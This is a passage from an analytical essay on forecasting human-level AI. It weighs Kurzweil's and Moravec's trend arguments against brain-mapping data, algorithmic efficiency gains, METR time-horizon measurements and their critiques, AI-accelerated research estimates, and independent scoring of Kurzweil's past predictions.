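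Brain mapping allows a rough check of the same kind. Scientists published a nearly complete wiring map of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and one of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons, in 2024. The number of neurons mapped therefore doubled just under nine times in 38 years, or once every 4.3 years. The human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, is another 19 doublings away. A complete map would arrive early in the next century at the same pace, or in about 2043 with yearly doublings. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and mapping has sped up a great deal recently, but Kurzweil's 2001 forecast of complete human maps in the 2020s looks far too early.

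Understanding has lagged behind even these maps. Decades after the worm's map appeared, researchers still could not predict the worm's behaviour from its wiring alone. They have done better with part of the fly's visual system. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial network with the fly's wiring and trained it to detect motion, using the training to fill in the connection strengths that the map did not give. Many of the network's units responded as the corresponding real neurons do. This is still a long way from a theory of human thought, but it is encouraging for Kurzweil, who in 2001 had offered Lloyd Watts's working model of the brain's sound-processing pathways as an early example of such modelling.

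Neither side had measured how fast software was improving. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* finds that Allen and Greaves offered little support for their claim that software would come too slowly. AI Impacts' reconstruction of Kurzweil's argument notes that he expected software to develop fast but did not express this in years or compare it with the pace of hardware.

### The 43-million-fold speed-up

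Kurzweil told O'Keefe in 2013 that "both hardware and software are progressing exponentially". His most striking evidence for software, given in his reply to Allen, was about linear programming, an optimisation method. The mathematician Martin Grötschel had described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold speed-up, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

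The numbers appear to come from a test by Robert Bixby, a developer of the optimisation program CPLEX. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes how he ran old and new versions of the program on a single computer from the early 2000s. The problem had 401,640 constraints and about 1.6 million variables. The 1988 version took 29.8 days and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, so the software had become about 43,500 times faster on this problem. Bixby measured that gain, but the figure of 82 years seems to have been calculated by multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 to allow for slower computers in 1988.

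It also came from one unusually favourable problem. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports an average gain of 3,300 times over a whole set of problems. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares the best programs from the start and end of the next two decades. It also covers mixed-integer problems, in which some quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers.

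| Test | Period | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware | Doubling time of algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single planning problem | 1988–2003 | 43,500 times | about 1,000 times | 1 year |
| Average linear problem, Bixby | 1988–2004 | 3,300 times | 1,600 times | 1.4 years |
| Average linear problem, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 9 times | 20 times | 6 years |
| Average mixed-integer problem, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 50 times | 20 times | 3.4 years |

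The fast period for linear programming was over by the time Kurzweil cited the example in 2011. Bixby wrote in 2015 that there had been little progress since 2004. But the averages understate the later gains, because they cannot properly count problems that the old programs never finished. Koch and colleagues found many problems that new programs solve in seconds but old ones could not solve in any reasonable time.

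The history gives Kurzweil some support on expert pessimism. In the mid-1980s, specialists believed that linear programming software had improved about as much as it could, just before it became thousands of times faster. But everyone already knew what a correct solution to a linear program was, and the 1988 software could find one given enough time. Both versions in Bixby's test used the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig had invented in 1947. Allen and Greaves, by contrast, were writing about abilities that no program had at any speed.

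### How fast AI algorithms have improved

AI researchers now have a more relevant measure, the amount of computation needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that training a network to match AlexNet at image recognition took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months.

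For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. This is the near-tripling each year that upset Cotra's forecast. They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, relating each system's score to its size, training data and date. They attributed whatever size and data could not explain to better algorithms. In 2025 Ho and others combined many tests on one scale and found a somewhat higher rate, broadly consistent with the earlier one.

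Such rates are faster than that of the price-performance of AI chips, which has doubled about every 1.7 years. They seem to confirm at least Kurzweil's claim that software improves exponentially.

Earlier estimates implied a total efficiency gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, but in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the gain on small models was less than 100 times. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured how much efficiency each had contributed. Together these innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10, and the researchers estimated that those they had not tested added less than another factor of 10.

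Most of the difference came from the switch to transformers from an older kind of recurrent network. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so tests on small models barely reveal it. Suppose two designs perform equally well at some small scale, and that beyond it the old design needs C^1.2 units of computation to match what the new one does with C. (The 1.2 is invented for illustration.) The new design then saves a factor of C^0.2:

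| Computation used by the new design | Saving over the old design |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 times |
| 1 million | 16 times |
| 1 billion | 63 times |

The saving rises down the table as a developer buys more computing, even if the algorithm stays the same. When Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this effect of scale, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the transformer.

This finding partly supports Moravec's view that software follows hardware, because some algorithms show their value only on big machines. But it also means that Kurzweil's two exponentials are not fully independent. A forecaster who multiplies a trend in computing by a separate trend in efficiency assumes that the efficiency trend would continue if growth in computing slowed. On this evidence, efficiency gains would slow too, particularly if no one found a new design with a similar advantage.

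### Progress without a theory of the brain

According to AI Impacts, Allen and Greaves argued that the necessary software could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, and they expected all three to be slow. They may well have been right about neuroscience. But developers took the third route and got much further than Allen and Greaves expected, without first explaining how people think. In 2011 they illustrated the narrowness of AI with medical programs that contained detailed knowledge of the human body but could not infer that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. Language models now make this kind of inference easily.

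Protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, is a similar case. In 2010 Myers listed it among the unsolved first steps towards simulating a brain from its genome. Ten years later DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. It had learned from roughly 170,000 known structures and did not simulate the folding process. The complexity brake applies to explanations, but a trained network can sometimes make accurate predictions without an explanation.

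Kurzweil partly anticipated this. He wrote in a 2001 essay that engineers would "evolve and train" systems built from large neural nets, and that machines would gather knowledge by reading the world's books and journals. He expected them to read with understanding by the 2010s, which was a few years too early. But he called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario", and most of his argument about software was about the genome, scanning and specialised brain regions.

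The measured rates therefore show that useful software can improve quickly, which Allen and Greaves doubted. They don't supply the date Kurzweil needs, because they track the computation required for results that some system has already achieved. If matching GPT-3's performance takes a third as much computation each year, developers can use what they save to build more capable models. But a forecast of human-level AI also requires knowing how much more computation such a system needs, and whether today's training methods can produce it at all. Myers made this complaint about neuroscience in 2010, when he wrote that Kurzweil had no way to measure "how much we need to know". If the remaining abilities depend on another design as important as the transformer, the average rate since 2012 is a weak guide, because so much of that improvement came from the transformer, and nobody had forecast when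 it would be invented.

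## Extending curves of measured AI capability to a date

A forecaster who extends a curve of measured capability doesn't have to estimate how much software is still missing. The best-known such curve comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

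### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which a fitted curve predicts that the system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

METR starts with tasks that have a clear goal and that a program can score. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these people don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that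 a new hire could finish in two hours. Someone who already worked on the project might be much faster.

Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

where p is the probability of success and t is the task's length in human time. METR chooses h and β separately for each AI system to match its results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the right-hand side is 1 and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The table gives an invented system with a horizon of four hours and a β of 2/3.

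| Task length | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 72% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 28% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

This system has a 50% horizon of four hours but an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes. These horizons measure how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The success rates are averages across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular four-hour task can be well above or below 50%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

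The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line:

log h = a + b × date

The doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope b. METR calculates the horizons without using release dates, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line.

### A shortening doubling time

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with an R² of 0.98 for the fitted line. In January 2026 METR moved to version 1.1 of the task set, which has 228 tasks, and fits to the newer data give a doubling time of about four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, puts it at 3.6 months.

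A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. In January 2026 Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 already had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

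Part of the drop in doubling time from seven months to four comes from the choice of tasks and years. METR did not recalculate results for all the older systems on the new tasks, so the two rates don't cover the same period. METR (2026) also says that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes.

### Running out of long tasks

By spring 2026 the best systems could do most of METR's tasks. In May METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

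With so few tasks, one result can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a system has the same β as in the example and those five tasks alone determine its horizon. If it solves three of them instead of two, its odds of success rise from 2/3 to 3/2, a factor of 2.25. Since the horizon grows as the odds to the power 1/β, it rises by a factor of 2.25^1.5, or about 3.4. The actual estimate also uses shorter tasks, which make it more stable but provide little information about performance on tasks longer than 16 hours.

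The lengths of long tasks are uncertain too. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the rest.

Better results on easy tasks can lower a system's measured horizon. In a research note that METR published in March 2026, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to nine when every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes was counted as a success. The logistic curve can't easily fit occasional failures on very easy tasks. Those failures make it shallower, which extends its other end towards longer tasks. Removing them makes the curve steeper again and shortens the horizon.

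The choice of tasks had a larger effect. Leaving out the roughly 15% that are public cut the Opus 4.6 horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and the note's author thought the scores were genuine.

### Which errors affect the forecast

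If a mistake makes every task look twice as long, every horizon doubles. This raises the line on the logarithmic chart without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. Only mistakes that affect long and short tasks differently can change the doubling time.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data in late November and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR also ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length. Including them increases the estimated task lengths and raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

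A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts a forecast by about four months at the latest rate and eight at the original one. Kurzweil's claim that large errors barely move the date therefore holds better here than it did for the brain. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error that would change the slope of the trend. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, their speed would make long tasks look too short, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports.

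METR's formula assumes that multiplying task length by the same factor always adds the same difficulty, so going from three minutes to 30 should be as hard as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They replaced it with a flexible curve, fitted to 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length elsewhere. A system can therefore cross the two-to-30-minute range with a small improvement, and the jump from three minutes to 30 is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours.

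GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and some of the growth over the next year or two therefore reflects an easy stretch of the scale. That stretch doesn't explain the recent acceleration, because the leading systems have had horizons above 30 minutes since early 2025. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential growth itself. But if one easy stretch exists, there could be other easy or hard stretches among tasks longer than any METR has tested, and the line would bend when systems reached them.

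### A sigmoid and the measurements that followed

Ge, Bastani and Bastani made the most direct challenge to METR's trend line in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to the time horizons of 15 leading systems up to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. They concluded that capabilities might soon level off.

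A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so one can work out the ceiling their fit implies. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR gave OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes. Linear interpolation between them gives about 1 hour 43 minutes on 6 June, the fit's inflection point. The fitted curve misses the data by about five minutes on average, so its ceiling should be close to twice that interpolated value, or roughly three and a half hours.

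The table compares this ceiling with what METR measured afterwards.

| System | Added by METR | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Tasks | Multiple of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November or December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | original | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | version 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | version 1.1 | at least 4.7 |

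Opus 4.5 is the fairest comparison because METR measured it on the same tasks that Ge and colleagues used. Its horizon was above the ceiling before their paper appeared, although *How to game the METR plot* points out that its interval is wide, and the lower end is below the ceiling. The estimates for the two later systems are above the ceiling even at their lower ends. METR had changed its tasks by then, but Opus 4.5 scored about five hours on both sets, so the change can't account for much of the rise. Even the lower figure for Opus 4.6, based on private tasks alone, is twice the ceiling.

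The fitting method helps to explain the miss. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimises errors in its logarithm. When errors are measured in minutes, a curve can be off by a large factor for early systems, whose horizons were seconds, and barely add to the total error. The last few systems then determine the curve's shape, and a short run of steady gains looks like the middle of an S-curve. As before, the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, which METR gives as a reason for not fitting a logistic trend.

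Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that later data have tested less severely than their first. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, which means training models to work through a problem at length before answering. They put the first curve's inflection point in November 2024 and the second's in June 2026. The model roughly follows METR's line until July 2026 and then flattens. Kinniment and colleagues found no such flattening that November, though METR needed longer and more open-ended tasks to test the newer systems.

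They also proved that a product of staggered S-curves keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. This resembles Kurzweil's chain of technologies, but they draw the opposite conclusion: growth will stop unless somebody invents another technique as important as reasoning. They are right that the trend line can't guarantee such an invention. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable models fit the version 1.1 data about equally well but give very different forecasts. A forecaster who prefers the straight line needs an argument for why the inventions will keep coming.

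### The same progress without hours

Epoch AI measures progress on a scale that uses no human times. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, by giving each AI system an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. It chooses them so that a logistic curve predicts the scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply a benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. A system whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Systems that have taken several benchmarks link them together, so Epoch AI can extend the scale with harder tests when the old ones become too easy. METR has to find people to spend days on each new task.

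Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, ahead of that trend.

A rise of 14 points a year is a straight line on an ordinary chart, while METR's trend is exponential. They can still describe the same progress. Taking logarithms of METR's formula gives

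log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

which has the same form as Epoch AI's, with log h as the system's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. If ability rises by the same amount each year, h grows exponentially. If 14 points corresponded to three doublings of the time horizon, for example, about 4.7 points would equal one doubling. Whether AI is improving "exponentially" therefore depends partly on the unit.

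Gregory Lewis's August 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so one extra point or doubling need not always represent the same amount of ability. This is a strong objection to claims that AI in general is speeding up or slowing down. It is a weaker objection to forecasts of when a system will manage a particular kind of task, because these need only the date when the curve crosses a value, though that value must still correspond to something outside the test.

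The index offers no natural choice, since neither 174 nor 200 corresponds to anything in human work. Hours of work sound like a measure an employer would recognise, which makes it easier to overlook how much METR's tasks differ from most jobs.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks suit machines because they come with complete instructions and automatic scoring. Developers can use the same kind of scoring in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures of progress but noted that these measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

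In its November 2026 update METR therefore added tasks that call for judgement. It asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There were still signs of progress. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But a doubling time can't be calculated from a few verbal grades, and Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

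Companies have found similar results in their own work. OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 46% rate implies a 50% horizon of only a few hours on real assignments, when the best systems had already passed 16 hours on METR's tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

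Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the internal horizons at OpenAI and Google with those that forecasters had projected by converting Epoch AI's index into METR's hours. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

A gap of that size would matter little if it stayed constant. Real work would follow the same trend five doublings later, which is 18 months at the latest rate or about three years at the original one. METR has some evidence for a constant gap, because it found similar exponential trends in other fields with very different horizons. Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. Four months at one company is too short to establish a separate trend. But if he is right, a forecaster who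 extends METR's curve is using the wrong growth rate as well as the wrong starting point, and the error in the date will keep growing.

### Choosing the finish line

Even a perfect curve gives a date only after someone decides which value counts as human-level, and nothing in METR's data marks that value.

The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 and extends it to two possible thresholds, a working month (167 hours, 3.4 doublings away) and a working year (2,000 hours, seven doublings away).

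| Threshold at 50% success | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| One working year | June 2028 | May 2030 |

The dates run from 2027 to 2030, a narrow range for this subject, and other reasonable choices would widen it. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds three doublings if the curve has the slope in the earlier example, which is 11 months at the faster rate and 21 at the slower one. If performance on real work trails performance on the tests by a constant factor of 33, that adds 18 months at the faster rate and three years at the slower one. With that gap and the slower rate, a system would reach tasks that take a person a working year in 2033, still at 50% success.

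Either threshold is defensible. A manager can usually divide a large project into pieces that take less than a month, so a machine that handled month-long pieces might do most of it. But someone has to choose the pieces and notice when the plan is failing. METR also deliberately excludes work that splits up easily, so it would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. People spend years learning how their organisation works, and none of METR's tasks requires anything like that. Checking the longer threshold directly would mean paying several people to spend a year on the same task.

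Some forecasters think the line has to bend upwards. If an AI system could do everything people can do at least as well, it would succeed at tasks of any length people could manage, and its horizon would be infinite. A steady exponential never gets there, so on this argument doubling times must shrink. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time. The total for infinitely many doublings is

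3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months

and the horizon becomes infinite in May 2029. No threshold is needed, but the shrinkage now decides the date. If each doubling takes only 5% less time than the last, the total is 72 months and the date is 2032. The difference between 5% and 10% is hard to detect in a handful of noisy measurements.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much depends on such judgements. Its model includes the time horizon an AI system would need to automate coding completely, a value the forecasters set themselves. In December 2025 they forecast full automation of coding several years later than in their April 2025 model, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before then. In spring 2026 they moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, citing faster growth in METR's time horizons and the strength of new coding systems. By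 November they were forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system that does the job of the best human AI researchers, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.

That milestone is narrower than human-level AI, because a machine could excel at AI research and still be poor at other intellectual work. The project regards it as decisive because such a system could help build its successors. New measurements prompted part of the spring revision, but the December revision came mostly from a changed view about feedback, and a curve of past horizons can't show whether that view is right.

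### Is AI speeding up its own improvement?

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is easier to test directly now that AI systems write code and run experiments, because researchers can study how much these systems speed up AI research.

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

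If this is right, the feedback is far stronger than Kurzweil's hardware chart shows. The growth rate of his fitted curve doubles about every 57 years, while the growth rate of Anthropic's models doubled in roughly two. But Kurzweil described a process that had continued for a century, and METR compared only two short periods at one company. A single good new tool would also increase the growth rate once, without any further acceleration.

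Outsiders can't examine the estimate closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR says it was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it lists the important redactions. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. The twofold figure is therefore an informed judgement by people who saw the data, and readers have to rely on METR's competence and independence.

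METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides some public evidence from a small pilot in which people spent eight hours making a training program run faster, each with a randomly assigned AI system. Those who had Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times faster. The random assignment makes this more convincing than asking researchers how much AI helps them. However, the pilot tested only one task with an easily measured goal, which is the kind of work where AI has improved most.

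Time horizons alone are not enough to estimate how much AI speeds up research. METR (2026) explains that converting them into a speed-up requires knowing how much time an AI system with a given horizon saves people on a task of a given length. Measuring that requires detailed records of people at work, such as screen recordings.

Faster coding also speeds up research only as far as the other work allows. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and AI makes the coding s times faster. The overall speed-up is

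1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / s)

which is 1.3 when coding is twice as fast and 1.8 when it is eight times as fast. It can never pass 2, however fast the coding gets. Thomas Kwa of METR has analysed Anthropic's productivity figures with bottlenecks of this kind in mind, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. They have reason to, because researchers can change how they work when code becomes nearly free. They might run many more experiments and spend less time deciding which are worth trying.

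If choosing and designing experiments is the bottleneck, the feedback depends on the kinds of judgement that METR found weakest and could not extrapolate. Another few doublings of the time horizon on coding tasks might then add little.

Computing power could be another limit. Experiments need chips, so a laboratory with a thousand times as many good ideas can't test them all on the same machines. Tom Davidson, who built on Cotra's model of AI progress, examined this problem in 2025. He thought a shortage of computing power would probably not stop AI from accelerating its own development at first, but could do so later, when the price and supply of hardware would limit the feedback in AI research.

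## How forecasts made this way have fared

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has three years left, but the dates for many of his other predictions have passed. Most of these are from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the 1999 book that gave the 2029 date and also described life in 2009 and 2019. He also based these predictions on the law of accelerating returns, so their accuracy is some evidence about his method.

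### The predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 of his predictions for 2009. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The "essentially correct" predictions were ones he expected to come true within a few years, which he thought close enough because the book makes its predictions by decade. Counting those 12, he marked 86% as correct.

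He had given a higher score that January. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, by the science journalist John Rennie, quotes him as counting 108 predictions in the same book, 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct.

Rennie's main complaint is that the predictions have too many loopholes. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and surroundings. Taken literally, this was false. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would do much of what computers did, it was already happening, since people could buy a BlackBerry smartphone in 2002. Three of the disputed predictions for 2009 show how much a prediction's accuracy can depend on how it is interpreted.

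| Prediction | Kurzweil's defence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional chips are common | Makers of image sensors and some other chips stack their circuits | A 2008 market survey expected them to have only 6% of the market outside memory by 2015 |
| People commonly use phones that translate speech | Several translation apps appeared during 2009 | An app that has just gone on sale is not yet in common use |
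| People typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies | A processor with several cores counts as several computers | Hardly anyone else counts computers this way |

Kurzweil replied that critics pick out his failures. He complained that one commentator had listed five false predictions and only three accurate ones. He had a point, and having other people score every prediction would fix the problem.

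For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. He recruited them on LessWrong and Reddit's futurology page, where users were probably not very hostile to Kurzweil. Eighteen people volunteered and nine took part, each working through the statements in a different random order, according to the methods post for *Assessing Kurzweil*. Malo Bourgon ran a separate assessment with other volunteers. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 assessors, who made 3,078 ratings.

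| Who scored | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Bourgon's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

The assessors of the predictions for 2019 agreed unanimously on only five statements, and rated all five false. Kurzweil did especially badly on virtual reality. The New Atlantis reported that Alex Knapp of Forbes also found most of the predictions for 2009 wrong. One was that computing would have brought "continued economic expansion", but the world was in a deep recession in 2009.

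Even the independent scores are hard to interpret, because some predictions were much easier than others. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first prediction false and the second true, which gives a score of 50% for a passage whose only interesting claim was wrong. A score of 42% could still be better than chance, because most detailed statements about life ten years ahead would be false if someone made them up at random. Judging Kurzweil's skill would require other people's predictions from 1999 on the same questions, and nobody collected any.

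### Whether the hits support the 2029 date

A correct prediction supports the 2029 forecast only if it would have been less likely to come true were that forecast wrong. Portable computers would probably have become thinner and lighter whether or not human-level AI was thirty years away. Suppose a prediction like this had a 90% chance of coming true if Kurzweil is right about 2029 and an 85% chance if he is wrong. Each one that comes true then multiplies the odds that he is right by 0.90/0.85, an increase of only about 6%.

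The hits are not independent either, since one trend in the price of chips affects predictions about phones, music players and displays. If every pair of n predictions has a correlation of r, their average is about as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent predictions. With 147 predictions and a correlation of 0.2 (an invented but modest figure), this comes to about five. Five hits out of five, at 6% each, would raise the odds of human-level AI by 2029 by about a third.

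Predictions about what software can do are more relevant. Kurzweil's best one is in *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, where he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998. Deep Blue did so in 1997. But faster hardware led fairly directly to better chess because programmers already knew they could make a program stronger by letting it search more positions, and nobody had such a method for general intelligence.

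One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, looking back from 2020, thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. Speech recognition and translation had become good enough for everyday use only in the previous few years, and the commenter doubted that anyone extending the trends of 1999 would have predicted this. That counts in Kurzweil's favour, though it is odd that he did better on software when his main evidence was a hardware curve.

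The scores also fell with distance, from 42% at ten years to 24% at twenty, and the 2029 date is a thirty-year forecast from the same book. Some readers of Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil predicts the right events but gets their dates wrong. If he is consistently ten years early, human-level AI arrives in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, it arrives in 2059, sixty years after the book. The ratings aren't enough to tell which of these is right, and AI has progressed quickly enough since 2019 that the 2029 date may not need either correction.

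### Moravec's forecast for 2010

Moravec's forecast tests the hardware argument more directly. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, quotes him as confident in 1988 that exponential growth would produce "computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010".

The hardware arrived earlier than forecast. Moravec estimated at the time that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, and Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer for climate research, exceeded that speed in 2002. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed his higher estimate of 10^14 in 2005. Yet in 2010 no computer could hold an ordinary conversation or reliably name the objects in a photograph.

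In 1998 Moravec moved his forecast to the 2020s, arguing that human-level machines would appear only once they were cheap. Later events give this some support. AlexNet, for example, was trained on two video-game graphics cards, which researchers could afford to experiment with. But if Moravec's argument is right, the first computer to match his estimate of the brain's computing power marks only the start of a wait for cheaper machines. Counting from Blue Gene/L, that wait has already lasted 21 years.

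### The bet on a Turing test

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stakes are $20,000, which go to a charity of the winner's choice (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). This is the most precise version of the 2029 forecast, because the two men agreed on the rules in advance.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets them out. A committee of three, one representing each side and one neutral, chooses three judges and three human contestants whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three humans by text message for two hours each, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The computer and the humans may invent life stories. The computer passes if it meets two conditions:

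- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the four contestants from least to most human, its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the humans.

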